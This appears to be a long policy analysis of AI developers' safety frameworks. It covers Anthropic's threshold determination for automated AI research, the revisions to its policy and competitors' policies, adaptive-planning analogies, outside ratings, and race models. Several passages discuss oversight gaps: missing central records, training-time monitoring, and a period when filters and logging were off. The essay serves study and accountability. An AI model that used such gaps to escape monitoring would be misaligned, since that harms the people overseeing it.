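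The missing central records are the most worrying gap. Anthropic warned investors that, as Claude did more of the company's work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" and that people might find these processes hard to understand and control. Central records are Anthropic's main planned protection against this, and they were not due until 52 days after it announced that it had met the threshold.

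Anthropic's forecast had been fairly good. It had thought that AI might begin to automate research in early 2027, which is consistent with a determination in November based on models still to come. The weakness was that Anthropic had set dates for its safety measures and a threshold for its models' abilities, but had not promised to hold back the models if the measures were late. Bowman's *Checklist*, by contrast, requires the essential work to be finished before the next stage of capability begins.

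It is also unclear whether the determination makes an outside review compulsory, because the review requirement covers only risk reports on a model past the threshold. Anthropic based its determination on future models and has not named a current one that qualifies, so it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply, even though its plans for this threshold include outside review. If it publishes its next risk report within six months of the last, as promised, the answer should be clear by mid-February.

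Anthropic could also announce that it had met the threshold but not publish the strong safety argument it recommends to the whole industry. Such an argument would probably require rules for internal use and tight controls on even the most privileged staff.

### The steps of 30 November

Twenty days after the determination, Amodei announced three steps:

- Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment.
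- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.
- It would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Anthropic's policy did not require any of these steps when the threshold was reached, though the determination may well have influenced their timing. Amodei presented them as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he was proposing, and said that no incident had prompted the training delay. The company did not add the steps to its policy in the days that followed, and the July version was still current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

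The release pause does little to slow automated research, because a model that customers cannot use can still help Anthropic's staff build the next one. The pause mainly protects the public against misuse. The other two steps could slow the research, but probably not by much.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. During the Astra restrictions, OpenAI's researchers shifted about 85% of their computing power to other models. If Anthropic's staff made up for the same share of the lost work elsewhere, the delay would set the company's research back by only about six days, and it would not slow competitors at all.

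The 14-day wait is also short. The length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows by only about 9% in two weeks. The AI Futures Project has proposed a wait of nine months, about 20 times as long. Even so, two weeks gives staff time to test a new model before they rely on it, and the experiment could show the downsides of a longer wait.

The training delay can still be useful even if it has little effect on the date. For example, Anthropic could finish its central records before the next large training run begins, which might reduce the danger from that model far more than a few days' delay would. Whether Anthropic finishes them in time is a better test of the delay than the number of days gained.

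The steps still went further than Anthropic had led investors to expect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting in embedded evaluators. He took the core of its business plan to be using AI to improve AI, and thought the company expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. A month later, Anthropic did slow one part of its work on its own, but too briefly to put its position at much risk.

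Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei began calling for the industry to slow down on 12 September, while METR was still collecting the data that would show Anthropic speeding up. His defence is that stopping altogether would be neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. But he thinks companies must now slow down enough to develop powerful AI safely, and he hopes Anthropic's example will put pressure on others to follow.

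That defence explains why Anthropic would delay for a few weeks, but not why it would delay for a year or why it left the delay out of its policy. For example, a rule requiring a pause until the central records were working would have been a small burden if Anthropic finished them on time, and competitors could have copied it. Anthropic can now end all three steps whenever it chooses.

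## How plans are changed and whether companies keep to them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their safety frameworks since 2023, as they said they would. A company ought to change its plan when it learns something new, but it will also want to change a rule it finds too expensive, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason led to a change. Defence and flood planners reduce this problem through adaptive planning, in which they decide early which observations will make them change a plan and what they will do then.

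### Signposts, triggers and tipping points

In 1993, James Dewar and three colleagues at the research organisation RAND published *Assumption-Based Planning*, a method they had developed for the US Army. Planners start with an existing plan, list the assumptions it depends on and ask which of them could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each one that could, they choose a signpost, an event or measurement that would show the assumption weakening. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails.

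Anthropic's 2023 policy depended on at least two assumptions that later failed. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that it had expected some later protections might be impossible for one company to provide alone, but had hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed them. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. The test results were ambiguous, and the US federal government moved slowly. Anthropic had tried to influence events through its policy work, but it does not appear to have published signs that would show either assumption was failing, and its main hedge was a footnote about less careful competitors.

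Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues added a map of alternatives in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). They define a measure's adaptation tipping point as the conditions under which it would stop meeting its objective. For example, a dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre. Planners can work out which measures could follow without knowing which year that will happen. The result looks like a metro map, with each measure as a line that ends at its tipping point and stations where planners can change to another line.

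A trigger is the value of a signpost at which work on the next measure has to start. It must come before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to build.

### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, has protected the city from tidal floods since 1982. Its designers allowed for a sea-level rise of 8 mm a year until 2030. The sea has risen more slowly than that, so the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, expects it to last until about 2070.

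In its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, the agency prepared for a rise of about 90 cm by the end of the century and considered a worst case in which the highest water levels would rise by 2.7 m. It worked out several options, including improving the present barrier and building a new one farther downstream, rather than committing to one large project. It also asked local authorities to keep the necessary land free. The agency now intends to choose by 2040 and have the new defences working by 2070.

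Because preparation takes 30 years, the trigger depends heavily on how fast the sea is rising. If the present defences would stop being adequate after a further rise of 60 cm (an invented figure), the agency would have to set the trigger at 60 cm minus the rise it expects during those 30 years.

| Rate of rise | Rise during 30 years of preparation | Further rise at which work must start |
|---|---|---|
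| 4 mm a year | 12 cm | 48 cm |
| 9 mm a year, or 90 cm in a century | 27 cm | 33 cm |
| 27 mm a year, or 2.7 m in a century | 81 cm | Too late already |

At the fastest rate, the water would pass the 60 cm limit before the new defences were ready, even if work began today. The agency therefore monitors ten indicators, including the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes as well as sea level, and reviews the whole plan about every ten years. After the first full review, in 2023, it brought forward the date for raising river defences in London from 2065 to 2050.

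### What AI companies decide in advance

Safety frameworks already use tests of dangerous abilities as signposts and capability thresholds as triggers. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also allow for lead time. However, companies mostly lack a map of routes.

Companies come closest to having a plan with a clear signpost, trigger and response in their day-to-day monitoring. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that these teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, even if they are still unsure whether the breach is real.

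Companies prepare less well for larger decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 framework, points out that a model at the High threshold for self-improvement would call only for security controls. Tighter security would do little to slow the research that such a model had sped up. OpenAI's legal-compliance framework contains a more promising idea. When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk from a model, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. These conditions are signposts in Dewar's sense, but they would be much more useful to outsiders if OpenAI published them for each model.

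Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a clear lead in automating AI research. It has also written down what it will do in two other situations. If all its close competitors have strong safety arguments, it will match their protections, and delay if necessary. If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

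Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's plan covers more extreme cases but omits the most likely one, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safety measures. He expects that Anthropic would go ahead in that case if it thought its own precautions were sufficiently better.

Planners also have to keep their options open. The Environment Agency asks for land to be left free for a barrier it may never build. An AI company would do the equivalent by arranging its contracts, finances and computer systems so that it could stop training for several months. Mowshowitz thinks a company has to commit itself to keeping this ability, and worries that Anthropic will no longer be prepared to use it. A company that has promised investors rapid growth and rented computing power for years ahead may lose this ability without ever deciding to give it up.

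AI companies also have more control over their triggers than flood planners do, because they design the tests, run most of them and decide what the results mean. The Environment Agency can change its plan, but anyone can read a tide gauge. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, but the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. OpenAI's framework allows senior managers to reject the safeguards their own advisers recommend, although a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold after a model has reached it.

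### The revisions so far

A revision loosens a framework if it permits something the company had ruled out, and tightens it if it adds a duty. A revision counts as learning if experience showed that the old rule did not work and the new one serves the same purpose better. The table sorts the main changes this way, though some of the labels are debatable.

| Date | Change | Reason or purpose | Type |
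|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaced fixed tests with an argument that a model is far enough below each threshold | Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious | Learning |
| October 2024 | Anthropic stopped requiring protection for less dangerous models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers | These models had not reached harmful thresholds | Loosening |
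| February 2025 | Google DeepMind presented some protections as recommendations for the industry | They do little good unless others adopt them | Loosening |
| March 2025 | Anthropic added a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes with moderate resources | To clarify when it would need stronger safeguards | Tightening |
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | Loosening |
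| April 2025 | OpenAI reduced four risk levels to two and stopped tracking persuasion | Sharper focus on the most important risks | Mostly loosening |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard | Theft by insiders would add little to the risk | Loosening |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation | To cover models that could change people's beliefs on a large scale | Tightening |
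| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back models without adequate safeguards, and added roadmaps and risk reports | A lone pause could make the world less safe | Loosening, with more disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Stronger outside oversight | Tightening |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind added a lower tier of thresholds | To cover significant but less than severe harm | Tightening |
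| August 2026 | OpenAI extended monitoring during training and announced a rewrite | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Tightening |

The companies tended to loosen rules that were already a burden or soon would be. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the company first had to meet it. The new thresholds mostly concerned abilities that models did not yet have, so they imposed little burden at the time. The clearest exception is the burdensome extra monitoring that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach.

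In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step, and so might have underestimated what the models could do. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed both more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them. It then lengthened the interval between tests. This change may have been justified, but relaxing a rule after breaking it is likely to raise some suspicion. Outsiders would probably not have known about the lapses if Anthropic had not published them.

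Anthropic also dropped its promise to define tests one level ahead, which was a more serious loss. Bowman had wanted almost exactly this in his *Checklist*. Anthropic reasonably argued that abilities do not arrive in levels, but it could have promised to have tests ready a fixed time before it expected to need them. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

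OpenAI's 2025 changes were also mixed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company presented them as stronger requirements for safeguards and clearer guidance on testing and decisions. The update also dropped the Low and Medium risk levels and the persuasion category. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that the two levels had no direct effect, since OpenAI would release a Medium model anyway, but argues that they helped people compare models and see how close each was to danger. OpenAI's legal-compliance framework has since brought persuasion back by covering harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

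Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the next OpenAI revision will be more important because models are now reaching critical thresholds that OpenAI could only imagine when it wrote most of its framework in 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December, so it is releasing models at its highest risk level under rules it has described as out of date, along with newer requirements announced in separate posts.

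### The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. Nine months later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge with company plans, recommendations for the industry and a few promises that depend on what competitors do.

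Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy was that if a careful company paused alone, careless ones could take the lead. It also argued that one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. For example, RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and says it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the remaining levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It preferred to change the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

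Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had described the idea of if-then commitments in 2024. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, he wrote that he expected the change to upset people who had seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

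Williams and Freund trace how that warning grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, it could do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that it would then also urge the US government to act. The old policy thus started from strict protections that Anthropic could lower if competitors were careless, while the current one starts from weaker protections that Anthropic will raise if competitors are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

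The two researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it, with reservations. They see three choices for a company that cannot meet its own standard. It can pause and fall behind, use the exception and argue that its models add little risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because it is honest. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and Anthropic kept all its existing protections. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything comparable to Anthropic's risk reports.

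They also mention the argument that the old policy gave companies a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so might require them to pause. Later events offer some support for this. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, when the announcement did not oblige it to stop anything. It is hard to know whether it would have been as willing to announce this under the old rules. But the lack of an automatic pause also made the announcement less useful.

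Mowshowitz objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also thinks the new policy would be weak even if Anthropic had never promised more. Anthropic can change the policy at any time and decides for itself whether its safety argument is strong, so the public has to trust the company. Anyone who wants a result badly enough can write a safety argument that they themselves find convincing. He thinks the old safety levels were valuable because they constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit that it had broken its promises.

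Later revisions addressed some of these concerns. In April, Anthropic clarified that it might pause even when the policy did not require it, and later that month it gave the trust its power over outside reviews. The company also held back Mythos Preview in April and delayed a large training run in November. These decisions suggest that its leaders still take the risks seriously, as Mowshowitz expected. The policy did not require either decision, which also fits his description of it as dependent on trust.

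Williams and Freund are right that the old pledge was weaker than it sounded. Its footnote could apply whenever a competitor was careless, which is a large exception in an industry with several competitors. But Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise that it could meet alone, such as finishing its central records of AI development before letting AI do most of its research. The argument against pausing alone indefinitely does not apply to a delay of a few months for a particular safeguard.

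### Whether a company can bind itself

A company that can rewrite its rules is still bound by them to some extent. It will keep a rule as long as keeping it has fewer drawbacks than changing it. The drawbacks of a change include embarrassment, lost trust, arguments inside the company and the time needed for approval.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapons filter costs a company $50 million a year, a long pause would cost $5 billion, and breaking or rewriting a safety promise would cost $500 million in lost business and staff. The company will build the filter, but it will rewrite the policy rather than accept the pause. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It built the filters its policy required, at what it calls reasonable cost, and rewrote the policy before the much more expensive levels applied. Voluntary rules can therefore lead to many useful protections and still fail when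 the most money is at stake, which may also be when the models are most dangerous.

Concern for reputation can discourage companies from changing their plans, but perhaps not enough. The February rewrite drew critical headlines, and Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. Nine months later, the company was still preparing to raise at least $56 billion from investors. Reputational pressure also requires outsiders to recognise a broken promise, which is harder when the standard is vague.

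Requiring board approval may not make Anthropic's safety plan much harder to change. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint directors but can't veto a change. Outsiders see the versions the board has approved but not any it may have rejected, so they can't tell how much the board resists changes.

Staff know more than directors about what happens day to day. Anthropic lets them report possible violations anonymously, gives the board quarterly updates on these reports and promises to protect people who make them. It does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Since July 2026, however, it has had to share the full text of risk reports with only 200 employees, instead of with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive for a fast-growing company to share so widely. Staff can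 also resign in protest, as Leike did at OpenAI. But the reporting system is meant for violations of the policy, not for concerns that the policy itself has become too weak.

California requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of making a significant change to the framework they use to comply with its AI safety law. Anthropic and OpenAI keep these frameworks separate from their voluntary policies, so they may be able to rewrite the voluntary policies without falling under this requirement.

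A notice period would be an easy improvement. A company could promise that any change that loosens its rules will take effect only after, say, 90 days, and will not apply to a model already in training. It could still correct mistakes, and would not need to delay stricter rules. But it could no longer lower a standard a week before a model had to meet it. The company could in principle change the notice period too, but if it did so just before a release, it would be hard to justify the change as a response to something it had learned.

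### What outside ratings have found

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours much tighter control of advanced AI, published an edition of its *AI Safety Index* in December 2025. Eight outside experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, risk assessment and preparation for threats to human existence. They based their grades on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

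| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | F | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− |

No company scored above a D for preparation against existential threats in either edition. The institute changed some indicators between editions, so small improvements may not mean much. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, which depend on how much the experts think a company should be doing. Both editions came before the 2026 rewrites and the two most important tests of the frameworks, Astra and automated AI research.

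*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, examined only the frameworks. It scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and organise responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Some of the criteria may not be possible to meet yet, since nobody can estimate AI risks precisely.

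These scores measure what companies promise. A company could score highly for a detailed framework and then ignore it, while one with a short framework could be very careful in practice.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check. By Williams and Freund's count, twelve companies had published a framework by March 2026. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories, and the other two, Nvidia and the coding company Magic, signed later. The original signatories without a framework included IBM, Samsung and Zhipu. Some signatories were late. xAI, for example, published a draft for the Paris deadline in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took about six.

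Checking whether companies follow their published frameworks is harder. In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to be open about their safety work but had not agreed on a deadline for publishing information about each model, so both sides could defend their interpretation.

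In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence, so some of these companies may have had good security that they did not disclose.

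Studies that rate companies on their published documents could not have detected the most serious known lapse at Anthropic. Since October 2024, the company's policy had allowed weaker filters for sufficiently trusted users if access controls and monitoring took their place. But for eleven months, contractors worked without the blocking filters while the logging that might have revealed misuse was also off.

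Evaluators working inside AI companies might be able to check whether the companies keep to their safety plans. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The rules for the pilot cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If the evaluators can compare OpenAI's written rules with its internal records, they could report whether the company does what it has promised, which would be a better test than grading the written rules again.

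## What one company can and cannot influence

A company can meet every goal on its roadmap and still miss its long-run target, because the danger to the public also depends on its competitors. Suppose five hypothetical developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the total risk is about 4.9% a year. If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.1%, the total falls only to about 4.0%.

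That developer could reduce the total risk more by changing its competitors' behaviour. If it left its own risk at 1% but persuaded the other four to halve theirs, the total would fall to about 3.0%. But it can only try to persuade its competitors, since it can't order them to improve a filter as it can its own staff.

### A model of the race

Competition can also push a developer to take risks it would rather avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of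 causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and his colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *se* to that team. But if it would have won anyway, which had a 1/*n* chance, lowering its safety only adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ*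 = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With five teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases with the same *µ*.

| Whose capability teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
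| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, and fewer teams usually do. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. If enmity is at its maximum of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead has a 90% chance of disaster.

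AI developers are probably closer to that case than they were in 2013, because they can test each other's released models. Their leads are also short. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks only a few months usually separate the American companies, and that their lead over China rarely exceeds six to twelve months.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival would have had a similar effect. But mergers can also concentrate power, which OpenAI now argues competition helps prevent.

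The model assumes one race with one winner, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a company in fifth place could cause one too. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a reliable AI system may also sell better. Its most important simplification is that each team chooses only once, so no team can watch a competitor, stop or make an agreement.

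### Whether competitors can stop together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and then models the problem.

In one model, two companies keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Every further advance by the leader risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. A company therefore compares the proportional gain in profit with the chance of disaster. For example, a step that permanently raised profits by 10% would be worth taking at any risk below about 9%, since 1.1 × 0.91 is just over 1.

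The company in this calculation counts only its own lost profits. The public would lose far more, so even two companies that coordinated perfectly might accept a risk that the public would not. In the model, a company with no active competitor also keeps going for a while.

Once the danger is high enough, each company would like to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going forever, which makes disaster certain. The same thing happens if each company doubts too strongly that the other is rational, because neither then expects its own pause to change what the other does.

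Better monitoring usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh find that at a middling level of trust, somewhat faster monitoring can lead each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. Monitoring has to become much faster before stopping is again in both companies' interest.

Together, the two models suggest that companies should share when they have paused, but not how capable their AI models are. Learning quickly that a competitor has stopped can help end a race, but knowing its capabilities can make the race more dangerous. An outside evaluator could in principle confirm a pause without revealing those capabilities. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was less suited to this purpose because it revealed to competitors that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before.

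People may also behave less calmly than the companies in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but each participant who chose it built up a risk to themselves, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results suggest that unsafe choices can come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. However, participants' unsafe choices put only themselves at risk, while a catastrophe caused by one AI company would also harm people outside the race.

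### Anthropic's argument against acting alone

Anthropic used similar reasoning in February 2026 to justify dropping its promise to hold back models without adequate protections. It calls this a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but no developer can make that happen alone. A careful company that paused alone would leave the least careful ones to set the pace, and could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

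The argument depends on what happens to the work a company gives up. Suppose one of the five developers in the earlier example shuts down. If its customers move to the other four and raise each one's risk from 1% to 1.25%, the total stays at about 4.9%. If they do not move, the total falls to about 3.9%. If the remaining developers are much less careful, the total could rise. A pause of a few weeks would probably move few customers, so the argument is much stronger against leaving the industry than against a short delay.

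Anthropic has also said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing public deliberation (reported in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The number of possible front-runners partly supports this view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The least cautious programme might determine the outcome. But few of those programmes could afford to train a frontier model, so an agreement among a handful of companies and two or three governments would cover most of the immediate danger.

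Critics dispute the idea that a company does better by racing whatever its competitors do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the situation is now so dangerous that it is irrational for anyone at a leading company to work on making models more capable, and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz quotes Irving in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and does not yet agree with him, but was less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier.

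Fudenberg and Koh's model helps explain the disagreement. When the danger is low, a company keeps developing regardless of what its competitor does, and stopping alone achieves little. When the danger is high and competitors can see each other stop, one company's pause may lead to another's. The effect of a pause therefore depends mainly on how dangerous the next models are, which developers cannot yet measure well.

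### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept three promises that take effect only when its competitors are in a particular position. It says commitments like these may help companies avoid drifting into a race to the bottom. The table shows what Anthropic would need to know to apply each promise. In the table, "highly capable" means past the company's threshold for automated AI research.

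| When the promise applies | What Anthropic will do | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong safety argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | How capable competitors' unreleased models are |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with highly capable models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can | How good their private safeguards and evidence are |
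| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | How well the safeguard works and what it costs |

Anthropic concedes that it often will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement. The first promise is especially hard to apply. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and were still unsure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic has no such access to data from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, let alone from a Chinese developer. It could decide in good faith that it has no clear lead, and outsiders could not show that it was wrong.

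The second promise is demanding because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless developer is enough to stop it from taking effect. If there are four competitors, and Anthropic is 90% sure of each one independently, it can be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To be 95% sure of all four, it would have to be almost 99% sure of each.

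Anthropic could apply the third promise most easily, since a competitor may publish its safeguard or let outsiders test it. But that promise is also the only one of the three that never requires a delay.

OpenAI's clause on competitors works in the opposite direction, because it lets the company adjust its own requirements after a rival's risky release. Outsiders can see a release, test some of its safeguards by attacking them, and check whether OpenAI announced the adjustment, as it promised to do. They would find it much harder to check OpenAI's judgement that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

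A release by a single careless developer might allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards and would mean that Anthropic's second promise did not apply. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. Outside evaluators could make this less likely. METR, which now works with both companies, might be able to tell each that the other's protections are strong without revealing trade secrets. Neither company has publicly asked it to do this.

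### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes that competition can also improve safety. In what Amodei calls a "race to the top", Anthropic shows that a careful practice is possible, and other companies then copy it to attract staff and customers. He stresses that he does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

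Several practices have spread in a way that fits this account. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic did, and twelve companies had one by March 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

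It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic caused. METR first proposed the idea of frameworks, and governments asked companies to publish them at the Seoul summit. OpenAI had its own reason to invite evaluators after the Hugging Face breach. Unless OpenAI made a very large decision in a few hours, it must also have decided to delay training before it read Amodei's essay. No other developer seems to have copied Anthropic's roadmap of dated goals, although Anthropic hoped they would.

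Standards have also fallen. In 2025, Google DeepMind began presenting some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic did much the same in 2026. Companies that watch each other for good practices can also learn which promises they can drop at little risk to themselves.

A leading company also accelerates the field, as Amodei concedes, and this may be the greatest drawback of leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are far from good enough, as he believes, the first race does not justify the second. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can lead on safety without having the most capable models.

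Open-weight models also limit what one company can influence, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warns that people who defend computer systems have only a short time to prepare for open-weight versions of Mythos. Anthropic's filters can keep an ability from most attackers for that long, and Project Glasswing used the time to repair software. But the filters can't stop attackers from using an open model that arrives some months later with the same ability.

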